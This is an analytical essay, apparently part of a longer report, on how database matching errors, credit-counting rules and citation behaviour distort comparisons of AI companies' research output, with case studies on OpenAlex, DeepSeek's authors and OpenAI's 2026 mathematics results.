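A paper adds to a company's count only if a database links it to that company. Software does most of this linking, and some companies' papers are much harder for it to recognise than others'. In an appendix to their 2023 comparison, Cottier and colleagues list the errors they found in OpenAlex, where OpenAI's record was one of the worst, and explain how they repaired them.

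### From an author's address to a company's total

OpenAlex starts with the text that gives an author's employer, such as "OpenAI, San Francisco". Its software tries to link this text to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list that gives each organization an identifier. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* says that papers refer to the University of British Columbia in almost 200,000 different ways, some of them misspelled. For most academic institutions, more than 98% of the links are correct, and the software finds more than 90% of the links it should. The results can be worse for companies, because they may have few papers for the software to learn from and names made of ordinary words. For example, OpenAlex credited a company called Optical Sciences with papers from the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center, which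 has no ROR entry of its own.

Sometimes there is no text to match. OpenAlex's record of the GPT-3 paper at first didn't mention OpenAI anywhere.

OpenAlex can fail to link a work to a company even when the raw text names the company. In 2023, a search for OpenAI's name in the raw text found 236 works, but OpenAlex had linked only 81 to the company, about a third as many. For DeepMind the figures were 1,182 and 801, or about two thirds. If these ratios are roughly the fraction of papers credited correctly (the $k$ in the earlier formula for a paper count), matching alone could produce a twofold difference in the counts for two laboratories with equally many papers.

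SenseTime's papers were filed under the wrong name, "Group Sense". About 98% of the works with that label had some form of "SenseTime" in the raw text, so Cottier and colleagues renamed the label. An analyst who searched for SenseTime without knowing this could have missed nearly all of the company's papers.

OpenAlex also wrongly credited OpenAI with a 2017 magazine reprint of the paper on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom. OpenAI had no part in the work, though one of the paper's authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked there by 2017. OpenAlex mixed up two authors' employers, placing Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI and Sutskever at Google. The reprint had 18,199 citations, nearly as many as the roughly 20,000 for all of OpenAI's papers in the final dataset, a total that leaves out later citations to older papers. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint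 by hand.

The next step, labeling each work by field, produced few errors. Cottier and colleagues checked 128 papers describing known machine-learning systems and found 125 of them in their dataset. They probably missed a larger share of obscure papers. They also checked the 100 most-cited works, and about four looked wrongly included, such as one on SciPy, a general software library for scientists.

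Finally, the same paper may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a copy on another website. In Cottier and colleagues' initial list, 14% of works had duplicate titles. They kept the most-cited version of each, but this method misses duplicates with different titles. Strauss and colleagues' data included an earlier version of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, with a different title and no citations, but not the paper itself, which had 13,000. Including those citations would have raised OpenAI's average from 278 per paper to about 480.

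### What the repairs changed

Cottier and colleagues repaired OpenAI's record by searching OpenAlex for the titles on the company's research page and correcting the authors' affiliations. This added 82 works and brought the total to 163. OpenAI's citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, but the company moved up only one place in the ranking by total citations.

OpenAI's citations per author per year fell from 163 to 96, because the repair nearly doubled its average number of authors per year, from 16 to 31. The raw data had therefore understated how much OpenAI published and overstated its citations per author by about 70%. A mistake of the same size would hardly have mattered for Microsoft, which had far more papers.

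Citation counts also differ between databases. Cottier and colleagues found 42,255 of their papers in Semantic Scholar, another free database, which reported 1.9 times as many citations on average as OpenAlex. The gap varied by company:

| Company | Semantic Scholar's citations relative to OpenAlex's |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.2 times |
| DeepMind | 3.6 times |
| Amazon | 2.3 times |
| Google, without DeepMind | 2.1 times |
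| Alibaba | 2.1 times |
| Microsoft | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 1.9 times |
| IBM | 1.6 times |

If Semantic Scholar's counts are right, OpenAlex understates OpenAI's citations about 2.6 times as badly as IBM's. But Semantic Scholar may also count some citations twice or include ones that don't exist, and Cottier and colleagues could not tell which database was more accurate. They kept OpenAlex's figures, partly because adjusting them would only have increased OpenAI and DeepMind's lead in citations per paper.

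### Has OpenAlex improved?

OpenAlex's coverage of authors' affiliations has improved, although it got worse first. OpenAlex launched a rewritten database in November 2025. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, compared the old and new versions on more than 13 million journal articles from large publishers. The share of 2023 articles with any institution recorded was 95% in the old version and 84% in the new one. For 2025 articles, it was 61% in the old version and 54% in the new one. Some publishers, including Elsevier, were not passing affiliations to Crossref, a registry that OpenAlex relies on, but the rewrite seems to have caused some of the loss.

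OpenAlex restored institutional affiliations to about 20 million works in early 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). It updated its matching software in August and September. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, then compared the result with Scopus, a commercial database. For 200 German institutions in 630 leading journals, OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions, but the two databases ranked the institutions almost identically (rank correlation 0.993).

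That is less reassuring for AI companies than for German universities, because the sample contained few companies and covered journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences and as preprints. One of the largest gaps in coverage was for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, where OpenAlex had 91 works from 2020 to 2025 and Scopus had 2,022. As late as 2025, Strauss and colleagues found OpenAI's and Anthropic's records so sparse that they had to add papers from the companies' websites. OpenAI's record has probably improved since 2023, but none of these checks measures by how much.

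OpenAlex has also fixed a fault in its searches by institution. These used to cover only a paper's first 100 authors, so a search for an organization missed any paper that listed all of its staff after that point. A company's report on its own model would usually have turned up anyway, because its staff fill the first 100 places too, so the fault mattered more for outside partners.

Organizations that pay $5,000 a year for membership can now correct their own records, usually within about a day. In *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, an OpenAlex user discussion started by Fattori (2026), Sterligov objected that paying members could end up with more papers and higher rankings than institutions that can't afford the fee. Any frontier lab could afford it, but a lab that doesn't care about its paper count has little reason to pay.

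Analysts can sometimes estimate how many papers with unknown affiliations came from industry. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) did this for AI preprints, using a checked sample from each year to divide them among groups such as universities and industry. This can correct the total for industry, but it can't show which company wrote a particular paper.

### One joint paper, counted five ways

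Even with perfect records, an analyst has to decide how to divide credit for joint papers. Suppose a paper has ten authors, six from Alder, one from Birch and three from a university. The first author is from the university and the last is from Alder.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by author | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fractional counting by organization | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
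| First author only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last author only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same rules apply to citations. If the paper has 30 citations, Birch gets all 30 under full counting, three under fractional counting by author, and none under the last two rules.

Cottier and colleagues used full counting and judged that it made little difference, because only 3.6% of their papers involved more than one of the selected companies. However, fractional counting also reduces a company's credit for papers written with university co-authors, which the 3.6% doesn't measure. The effect was large in Strauss and colleagues' data, where the eleven companies and universities received only about 5,100 credits for 9,439 papers. Most of the remaining credit presumably belonged to co-authors elsewhere.

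The choice between full and fractional counting can change a ranking. If Alder has 100 papers, each with half its authors from outside the company, and Birch has 60 papers written entirely by its own staff, Alder leads 100 to 60 under full counting but trails 50 to 60 under fractional counting. The choice also affects country rankings. *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020) found that India ranked fifth in the world by full counting and third by fractional counting.

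*The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012) recommends fractional counting for comparing universities, because full counting counts joint papers several times and these papers tend to attract more citations. I would also use fractional counting to estimate how much research each AI company did. But it favours laboratories that rarely work with outsiders, which may be the more secretive ones.

Counting only first authors is stricter. The 2026 study of AI start-ups used a similar method, counting the papers each company had led. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher. A company that lent a university team computing power and several engineers could get no credit under either rule.

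Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one organization. When an author had two employers, they preferred the eleven organizations they were tracking. A professor who worked for both Google and a university outside the eleven therefore counted entirely as Google.

### Subsidiaries, job moves and citation windows

OpenAlex often lists a company's offices separately and sometimes credits a paper to the wrong one. It assigned one well-known paper to "Meta (Israel)", although the Meta author had no known connection with that office. Cottier and colleagues avoided such errors by merging all of a company's entries, though they kept DeepMind separate from Google. The Emerging Technology Observatory also counts most significant subsidiaries as part of their parent companies, but some published rankings do not. CSET's ranking by share of papers at top conferences listed LinkedIn first and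 Microsoft 13th, even though Microsoft has owned LinkedIn since 2016.

When researchers change jobs, their earlier papers normally remain credited to their old employer. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, listed first and last on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. New citations to the paper still count for OpenAI, although much of the expertise behind it moved to a competitor. An analyst could track the researchers instead, but OpenAlex's author profiles also contain errors. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found eight false past employers in one of their own OpenAlex profiles and eleven in the other.

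The citation window, the number of years in which citations count, mostly affects companies below the top. When Cottier and colleagues shortened the window from three years after the publication year to one, the top five companies by total citations stayed the same, but Intel fell from sixth to eighth and Alibaba rose from eleventh to ninth. Citations per author were more sensitive to the window. Meta was about level with DeepMind under the short window, and about level with OpenAI when all citations counted.

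### Research on company websites

Databases find papers mainly through publishers' registrations and online archives. A company can bypass both by putting a report on its own website. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the GPT-2 paper, which Cottier and colleagues cite as a post on the OpenAI blog. Databases may still create a record for such a report if many other papers cite it, but a less cited one can easily go uncounted.

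Paper counts are most likely to miss model cards and blog posts. Companies post some technical reports as preprints, which can enter a count of all papers but not a count of conference papers. Software that looks for each author's employer may still find no match for the "GPT-4 Technical Report", because it lists OpenAI itself as the author.

Cottier and colleagues' correction didn't solve this problem, because they added only items from OpenAI's website that were already in OpenAlex. Adding everything on a company's publication list, as Strauss and colleagues did, gives a fuller picture of a small laboratory. But it makes the count harder to interpret, because a company can post any number of items, of any length, without peer review.

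### After the Georgetown tracker

Nothing has directly replaced PARAT, the Georgetown tracker that made company counts easy to look up. The Emerging Technology Observatory closed it on 11 May 2026 to concentrate on other projects, as it explains in *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*. The Observatory still offers AI figures for whole countries and a set of subject labels for works in OpenAlex.

An analyst could build a rough substitute by combining OpenAlex and the subject labels with the archived dataset, which lists each company's registry identifiers and the name patterns the team used to find that company's papers. The new company counts would include OpenAlex's matching errors. They also would not continue the old series, because the tracker used the observatory's own collection of papers. If a company's total jumped between the archived figures and the new ones, the change of database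 would be the first explanation to check.

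## What citations measure

Even if a database credited every paper to the right company, its citation counts would show only how often other researchers cite that company's work. For large groups of papers, these counts are a reasonable sign of influence on later research. They are much weaker evidence of how capable the company's best model is, partly because researchers cite papers for many reasons and can't cite what a company keeps secret.

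### Why authors cite

In the traditional account, which goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, authors cite a paper to acknowledge using its ideas, methods or results. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, point out that citation-based evaluations depend on this account, although authors often behave differently. In the studies they reviewed, up to 50% of citations were perfunctory, meaning that the cited work contributed nothing substantial to the new paper. Up to 40% were persuasive, meaning that authors cited the work to strengthen their own case.

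Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their research. Of 17,154 references, 54% had little or no influence. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with the cited paper's citation count, from 6% at one citation to 16% at 1,000 and 21% at 10,000. A very highly cited paper may therefore have been even more influential, compared with others, than its count suggests.

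Citations attract more citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked researchers to rate the quality of papers they had cited, and showed only some of them the papers' citation counts. Those who saw the counts rated papers in the less-cited half lower than the others did. According to *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), a paper also probably becomes more useful for persuading readers as its citations grow. Suppose that two equally good papers have 20 and 10 citations, and that each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to its current count. However long this continues, the first paper's expected share of the total stays at two thirds, purely because of its head start.

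Citations also track only one side of quality. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) summarises a 2019 review by Dag Aksnes, Liv Langfeldt and Paul Wouters, which treats research quality as a mixture of scientific relevance, plausibility, originality and value to society. Citations are a good proxy for scientific relevance. A company deciding whether to use a new training method would care at least as much about plausibility, because it needs to know whether the method works.

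### Citations and expert judgement

The United Kingdom regularly asks panels of experts to grade its universities' research, which lets researchers compare citations with expert opinion. In the 2014 round, the top grade was four stars, and each four-star paper brought a university roughly £10,000 a year.

*The Metric Tide* (2015), a statistical report by the English funding council HEFCE, compared the citation counts and grades of 148,755 papers and other outputs and found a rank correlation of only 0.25. For papers from 2008, the oldest in the assessment, the correlation was 0.38 overall, 0.48 in computer science and 0.68 in clinical medicine. When HEFCE used high citation counts to predict which of the 2008 computer science papers had four stars, the top grade, 70% of its predictions were right, but it identified only a third of the four-star papers. The review that commissioned the analysis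 concluded that such numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it.

Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, objected that the purpose of the exercise was to assess universities, not single papers. For each university and field, they compared the percentage of papers that received four stars with the percentage that were among the most-cited tenth for their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in economics, chemistry, clinical medicine and public health. In physics, using citations instead of experts would typically have changed a university's four-star percentage by about three points. Nobody had run the assessment twice, but according to Traag and Waltman's model, two panels of experts would probably have differed almost as much. Some panels also looked at citation data, which may have increased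 the agreement between citations and ratings.

Totals agreed even better, but this was misleading because large departments have more papers of every kind, so any two totals tend to rise together. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 for the number of top papers but 0.39 for the percentage of top papers. Traag and Waltman showed the effect of size by multiplying two unrelated random scores by the same institution size, which produced correlations of 0.7 to 0.8. Likewise, an AI company's total citations could correlate with the number of models it has released without indicating how good the best one is.

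### Why averaging doesn't fix withholding

Citations agree with experts better for universities than for single papers because random errors partly cancel out. One paper gets lucky and another is overlooked, but a university with many papers has some of each. Suppose that universities' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and that each paper's citation score equals its university's quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The correlation between a university's quality and the average score of $n$ papers is then

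$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 16/n}}$$

The correlation is 0.24 with one paper and 0.87 with 50. These numbers are invented and don't account for differences between papers at the same university, but they show how poor information about single papers can add up to good information about institutions.

Averaging removes only the errors that vary from paper to paper, which Bornmann and Leibel call noise. It does not remove bias, which pushes scores in a consistent direction. Experts can be biased too. Dix (2015), in *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process*, found signs that the 2014 computer science grades favoured some sub-areas, and so some universities, over others. Grading more papers from the same sub-areas would not have corrected this.

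Withholding can bias the average in the same way. A laboratory that keeps its most valuable results secret lowers the average quality of its published papers, however many it publishes. The table extends the invented example to AI laboratories with two kinds of systematic error. The first shifts all of a laboratory's scores by an amount that is unrelated to its quality and has a standard deviation of 1. The second, withholding, lowers a laboratory's scores by 1.5 points for every point of quality.

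| Papers per laboratory | Random errors only | With a shift unrelated to quality | With withholding that rises with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.97 |

The results in the last column get worse as the number of papers per laboratory rises. An analyst would see almost no relationship with one paper per laboratory, but a nearly perfect one in the wrong direction with 1,000. If withholding were milder, subtracting half a point for each point of quality, the ranking would stay roughly right. No one has a good estimate of how strong the real effect is.

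The British comparisons can't settle this, because the experts graded the same published work that other researchers cited. The universities also chose which papers to submit and had strong reasons to pick their best, while an AI company may have good reasons to keep its best work secret.

### Why company papers get more citations

Färber and Tampakis compared about 72,000 AI papers written only at universities, 1,500 written only at companies and 3,800 written jointly, all published from 2012 onwards. The company papers averaged 83.6 citations, nearly five times as many as the university papers, and the joint papers averaged 70. The gap seems to be particular to AI, since company papers in electrical engineering averaged slightly fewer citations than university papers.

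In a separate sample from five leading AI conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was five for both. Most of the difference in averages came from a few highly cited company papers.

The company papers may have been better, or companies may have had more computing power for ambitious experiments. Publicity could also have increased their citations. About 11% of company papers ranked near the top for both citations and online attention, compared with 6% of university papers, but good research would also produce this pattern.

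Companies also get citations by releasing tools. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* gives the example of PyTorch, a free software library from Meta that researchers use to build and train neural networks. Many of these researchers cite the PyTorch paper, which is good evidence that Meta made a useful tool. But anyone can use PyTorch, including Meta's competitors, so these citations are weak evidence of whose models are better.

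The same study found a large gap in citations by source of funding. Conference papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations if a technology company had funded them, 44 if they had only other funding and 10 if they acknowledged no funding. Its headline figures, which are less reliable, are that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers.

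To get these percentages, the study divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each, and it doesn't have 571 papers with at least 571. Each group therefore had to meet a different standard:

| Funding | Papers | h-index, and so the citations needed to count as high impact | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
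| Technology company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% |
| Other funding | 25,190 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 380 | 2% |

Company-funded papers did much better than unfunded ones despite having a higher threshold to meet, so that difference is real. The comparison with other funded papers is unfair, because a group five times as large will usually have a higher h-index and therefore a higher threshold. Funding type accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations, which is the square of the reported correlation of 0.133. The study incorrectly gives the figure as 13.3%.

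Companies could also raise their counts by citing each other, but this effect is too small to explain why the median for company-funded papers is twice that of other funded papers. Although the study calls company-funded research increasingly insular, the share of citations that company-funded papers gave to other company-funded papers was only two percentage points above the average for all groups. Papers with other funding and papers with none favoured their own group more strongly.

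### A few famous papers

Citations are unevenly distributed among companies. In the data that Färber and Tampakis used, which end in 2021, Google had over 74,000 citations for 222 papers, Microsoft nearly 17,000 for 110, and Facebook just under 10,000 for 80. Those three had almost 80% of all citations to papers written only by companies. IBM had more papers than Microsoft or Facebook but only about 3,000 citations.

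The Google paper that introduced BERT, a language model from 2018, had more than 15,000 citations, a fifth of the company's total. If Google had kept BERT secret, its citation total would have been about 20% lower and its paper count less than half a percent lower. Citation totals are therefore much more sensitive than paper counts to the loss of one major result. An outsider still couldn't detect the loss, because nobody knows how many citations an unpublished paper would have had.

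Hits like BERT make averages unreliable for small laboratories. In the conference sample, the standard deviation of citations to company papers was 633. If a laboratory published 50 papers drawn at random from that sample, the standard deviation of its average would be

$$\frac{633}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 90$$

citations per paper, which is more than the overall average of 80. This is a reason to be cautious about the citations-per-paper figures that favoured OpenAI in 2023.

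Traag and Waltman counted the share of papers in the most-cited tenth, which limits the effect of any single highly cited paper. This measure is sensible for judging a physics department, but less so for an AI laboratory, where one idea such as the transformer can matter more than the rest of a year's output.

OpenAI was not among the ten companies with the most citations in 2021, although it released the most capable model in the world less than two years later. The French car-parts maker Valeo ranked ninth. OpenAI may have been absent because the data left out preprints and organizations registered as non-profits.

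### Years of delay

New papers have few citations whether they are good or bad. In the British data, the correlation between citations and expert grades fell steadily for more recent papers:

| Year of publication | Correlation between citations and grade |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.38 |
| 2009 | 0.36 |
| 2010 | 0.35 |
| 2011 | 0.30 |
| 2012 | 0.25 |
| 2013 | 0.15 |

AI researchers tend to cite recent work, but the delay between publication and citation is still long compared with the pace of progress. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that conference papers most often cited work published two years earlier, and that the average age of the work they cited was about five years. If a paper from January 2024, when GPT-4 was still the most capable model, followed this pattern, it would get more citations in 2026 than in any other year. By then the top model on the Epoch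 Capabilities Index had changed several times.

An analyst who wants to know who is ahead now must therefore choose between recent counts that contain little information and better counts that are out of date. Faster signals don't solve the problem. HEFCE also looked at how often readers saved a paper in Mendeley, a reference manager, and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. For papers from 2013, the correlations with expert grades were 0.20 and 0.15, about as weak as for citations.

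### Citations as a record of use

Researchers who use a language model in their work often cite the paper or technical report that introduced it. *Transforming scholarly landscapes* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 148,501 papers outside computer science that cited at least one of 106 language models, up to February 2024. Researchers mostly used the models for problems in their own fields, such as predicting the function of proteins or the outcome of court cases. In the papers' abstracts, terms for running a model without further training outnumbered terms for fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task) by more than six to one.

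Citations of this sort have an advantage as a sign of capability, since a company can't lose them by hiding its methods. Anyone who used GPT-4 could cite OpenAI's report on it, however little the report disclosed. The citations also come from people who chose a model for a real task.

Researchers choose models for many reasons besides capability. BERT had the most citations per year from outside computer science, although by early 2024 it was far less capable than GPT-4. Pramanick and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from having few competitors at first and from its long record of successful use. Surely it also helped that researchers could download BERT for free and run it on modest computers. A closed model costs money for each use, and its owner can change or withdraw it, which makes experiments hard to repeat. By February 2024, citations were starting to shift towards newer models,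 including GPT-3, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. All four except GPT-3 were available to download.

Citation counts also depend on whether a model has a citable document. Pramanick and colleagues had to leave out proprietary models with no identifiable academic publication, however widely researchers used them. Suppose that researchers use Birch's model in 2,000 papers and Alder's in 1,000. Alder has published a technical report, which 90% of its users cite. Birch has only a web page, which 20% of its users cite in a form that a database can recognise. Alder gets 900 citations and Birch gets 400, although twice as many papers used Birch's model. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, so some users may cite the Llama 3 report instead.

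Citations to technical reports are better evidence of a model's popularity and openness than of its capability. Thousands of citations do show that a model was once good enough for serious work, which a paper count can't show. Citations would be most informative for comparing two models that both had technical reports, came out at about the same time, cost about the same and were equally easy to obtain.

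### Gaming and fabricated references

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Bornmann and Leibel quote Lawson and colleagues, who wrote in a 2025 paper that citations have already become a target for scientists. Scientists can raise their counts by citing their own earlier work, trading citations with colleagues or splitting one study into several papers.

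Large companies would find it easiest to inflate their citation counts by citing their own work. A company that publishes 400 papers a year and adds five unnecessary references to its own work in each gains 2,000 citations, while a company with 20 papers gains 100. Analysts can remove self-citations, but citations traded between friendly groups are much harder to identify. Start-ups with no product to show investors are probably the most tempted to game citations, so gaming is more likely to make weaker companies look stronger than they are.

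The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks employers and funders not to judge individual papers or researchers by the journals in which the work appears. Its main target is the impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. Ranking AI companies by their papers at top conferences is a similar shortcut, because it uses the venue as a substitute for the quality of the work.

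The ten principles of the Leiden Manifesto (2015) include using numbers to support expert judgement, letting the people under evaluation check the data, avoiding false precision and judging institutions against their own missions. Judging institutions by their missions is a problem for any ranking that includes Anthropic, whose low paper count is partly a deliberate result of its publication policy.

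Some specialists in citation analysis criticize DORA. Waltman and Traag argued in a later paper that the usual statistical objections to the impact factor don't justify a ban on using it to assess single articles. An article's own citation count is noisy, so under some conditions the journal's average is a better guide to the article's value. Expert review, the main alternative, is also expensive. Traag and Waltman cite an estimate of £246 million for the 2014 British assessment, most of which the universities spent on preparing their submissions.

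AI writing tools have added a newer problem, which is fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 cited at least one work that did not exist. The rate was one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025, so it rose about tenfold in a little over two years. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading.

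The audit covered biomedicine, and the rate in AI research could be quite different. Even a much higher rate would have little direct effect on company rankings, since a citation to a nonexistent paper normally adds nothing to any company's total. Researchers may cause a bigger problem when they cite real papers they haven't read because an AI tool suggested them. Those citations count in full, and a database can't distinguish them from the rest.

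## What papers, and their absence, can still show

Analysts who read papers instead of counting them can learn which companies' ideas other developers use, how a company trained its model, who works there and, in some recent cases, what its AI systems can do. They can also notice when expected papers don't appear.

### Whose ideas other companies use

One measure in the 2023 comparison by Cottier and colleagues required reading papers. Starting from a survey of large language models, they listed 26 techniques that companies had introduced and that at least one very large model used. The list includes the transformer and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They found the paper that first introduced each technique and credited its authors' employers. They then recorded which of the techniques were used in each of the ten publicly documented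 language models with the largest training runs.

| Company | Techniques introduced | Adoptions in the ten models | Adoptions per technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Google led because it introduced more techniques, which were on average about as popular as OpenAI's. Adoption is better evidence than a citation that a technique works, because a company that builds the technique into a large model risks an expensive training run. Other organizations made all 19 adoptions of OpenAI's techniques, since none of the ten models was OpenAI's.

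The ranking below Google is sensitive to which techniques are counted. If Cottier and colleagues had left out one technique, putting examples of a task into the prompt, Meta would have overtaken OpenAI. That technique must therefore account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions. Finding a technique's origin also took some judgement. They credited pre-normalization, which rescales the numbers entering each layer of a network to keep training stable, to a 2019 paper by two Facebook researchers, but the Megatron-LM paper cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT instead. Cottier and colleagues also dropped some techniques altogether. One was restarting an unstable training run from a saved copy, which they suspected many developers used without reporting it.

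The bigger problem is that the ten models did not include the best ones. Cottier and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about how they worked. Most leading companies have kept such details secret since then, so a repeat of the exercise now would mainly cover open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Adoption counts also can't include techniques that their inventors keep secret, while published techniques continue to add to the counts for years. So although the counts are a good record of who contributed to the methods that everyone shares, they are a poor guide to who is ahead. Google would keep gaining adoptions from the 2017 transformer even if it never published again. In mid-2023 it had nearly three times as many adoptions as OpenAI, although OpenAI had the most capable model.

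### Computing power and method

Technical reports on open-weight models often contain enough detail for an outsider to estimate how much computing power the training took. A standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a short piece of text), and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which matches the figure in Meta's own report.

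DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3. V3 still did better than the largest Llama 3 model on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. A careful reader of that report could have seen in December 2024 that DeepSeek had an unusually efficient method, which no count of its papers would have shown.

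The same report is the source of a famous and often misunderstood cost estimate. It put training at 2.79 million GPU hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) points out that this covers only the final training run, and that experts put the true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. The lower figure is roughly what a rival would pay to repeat the run using DeepSeek's published method. A rival that had to discover the method itself would also have to pay for many experiments and failed attempts.

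### What author lists reveal

Zegart and Johnston mainly studied the 223 people named in DeepSeek's five main papers, which appeared between January 2024 and February 2025. Thirty-one of them had worked on all five. DeepSeek also labelled people's roles, which few companies do. The V3 report lists 197 authors: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two with more than one role.

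The paper on R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, named 18 of its 194 contributors as "core". Four of the 18 had been the only core contributors to an earlier paper, so an outsider who had read it would already have known the names of some of the people behind R1.

Zegart and Johnston also compared DeepSeek's staff with the 265 authors of a report on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model:

| Group | People | Median citations | Median h-index |
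|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all authors with data | 211 | 249 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, authors of all five papers | 31 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI, authors of the o1 report | 265 | 338 | 6 |

According to one study, many of DeepSeek's central researchers were better published and more consistently cited than OpenAI's team. But the study compared DeepSeek's 31 most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list, including junior staff. When everyone at both companies is included, the typical DeepSeek author had fewer citations and a slightly higher h-index, so the two groups look much alike. The study is still evidence against the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced researchers.

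The study's career histories need more caution, because they come from OpenAlex, which can mix up people who share a name. More than half of the 201 authors with known affiliations had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, according to the study. But it also lists current employers such as Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which probably belong to other people with the same names. OpenAlex can also make the opposite mistake and split one person into two. Cottier and colleagues removed about 2% of all authors as apparent duplicates, and between 3% and 6% of those at Chinese companies.

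In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. The number of people who had worked on every paper was still 31. Anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so if the rules had stayed the same, these would be the same 31 people, and DeepSeek would have kept its whole core team for more than a year. That conclusion is likely at best, because the update used a stricter rule for including authors. It would still be useful to know, since outsiders can hardly learn from a benchmark whether rivals are hiring away a company's best researchers.

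The median DeepSeek author had 681 citations in the update, up from 249. Part of the increase came from citations to DeepSeek's own 2025 papers, so the researchers' counts rose after they had built the models that made them famous. A forecaster in 2024 would have seen only the lower counts.

### Results that AI systems produce

A paper written by an AI system can reveal a lot about that system even if the company withholds its staff's names. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased internal model, crediting the announcement to "OpenAI". Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* puts the total at 722 papers, more than four times the 163 OpenAI papers that Cottier and colleagues found for the whole period up to mid-2023.

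*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and the release includes statistics on how many problems the model attempted. Readers need the number of attempts to distinguish a model that usually succeeds from one that had thousands of tries.

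OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication shows why such papers can be better evidence than a benchmark score. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the ordinary way of multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $n^3$ operations. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI first found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and then proved on 24 November that no method can have a lower one. For large matrices, doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the number of operations by about 4.8 with the best possible method and by 8 with the ordinary one.

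Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so the model can't have memorised it, as people often worry models do with benchmarks. Outsiders also don't have to trust OpenAI's description of the model or wait for citations, because the exponent comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had already found their own proofs of the October half, and before the end of that month Shpilka (2026) had written one up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

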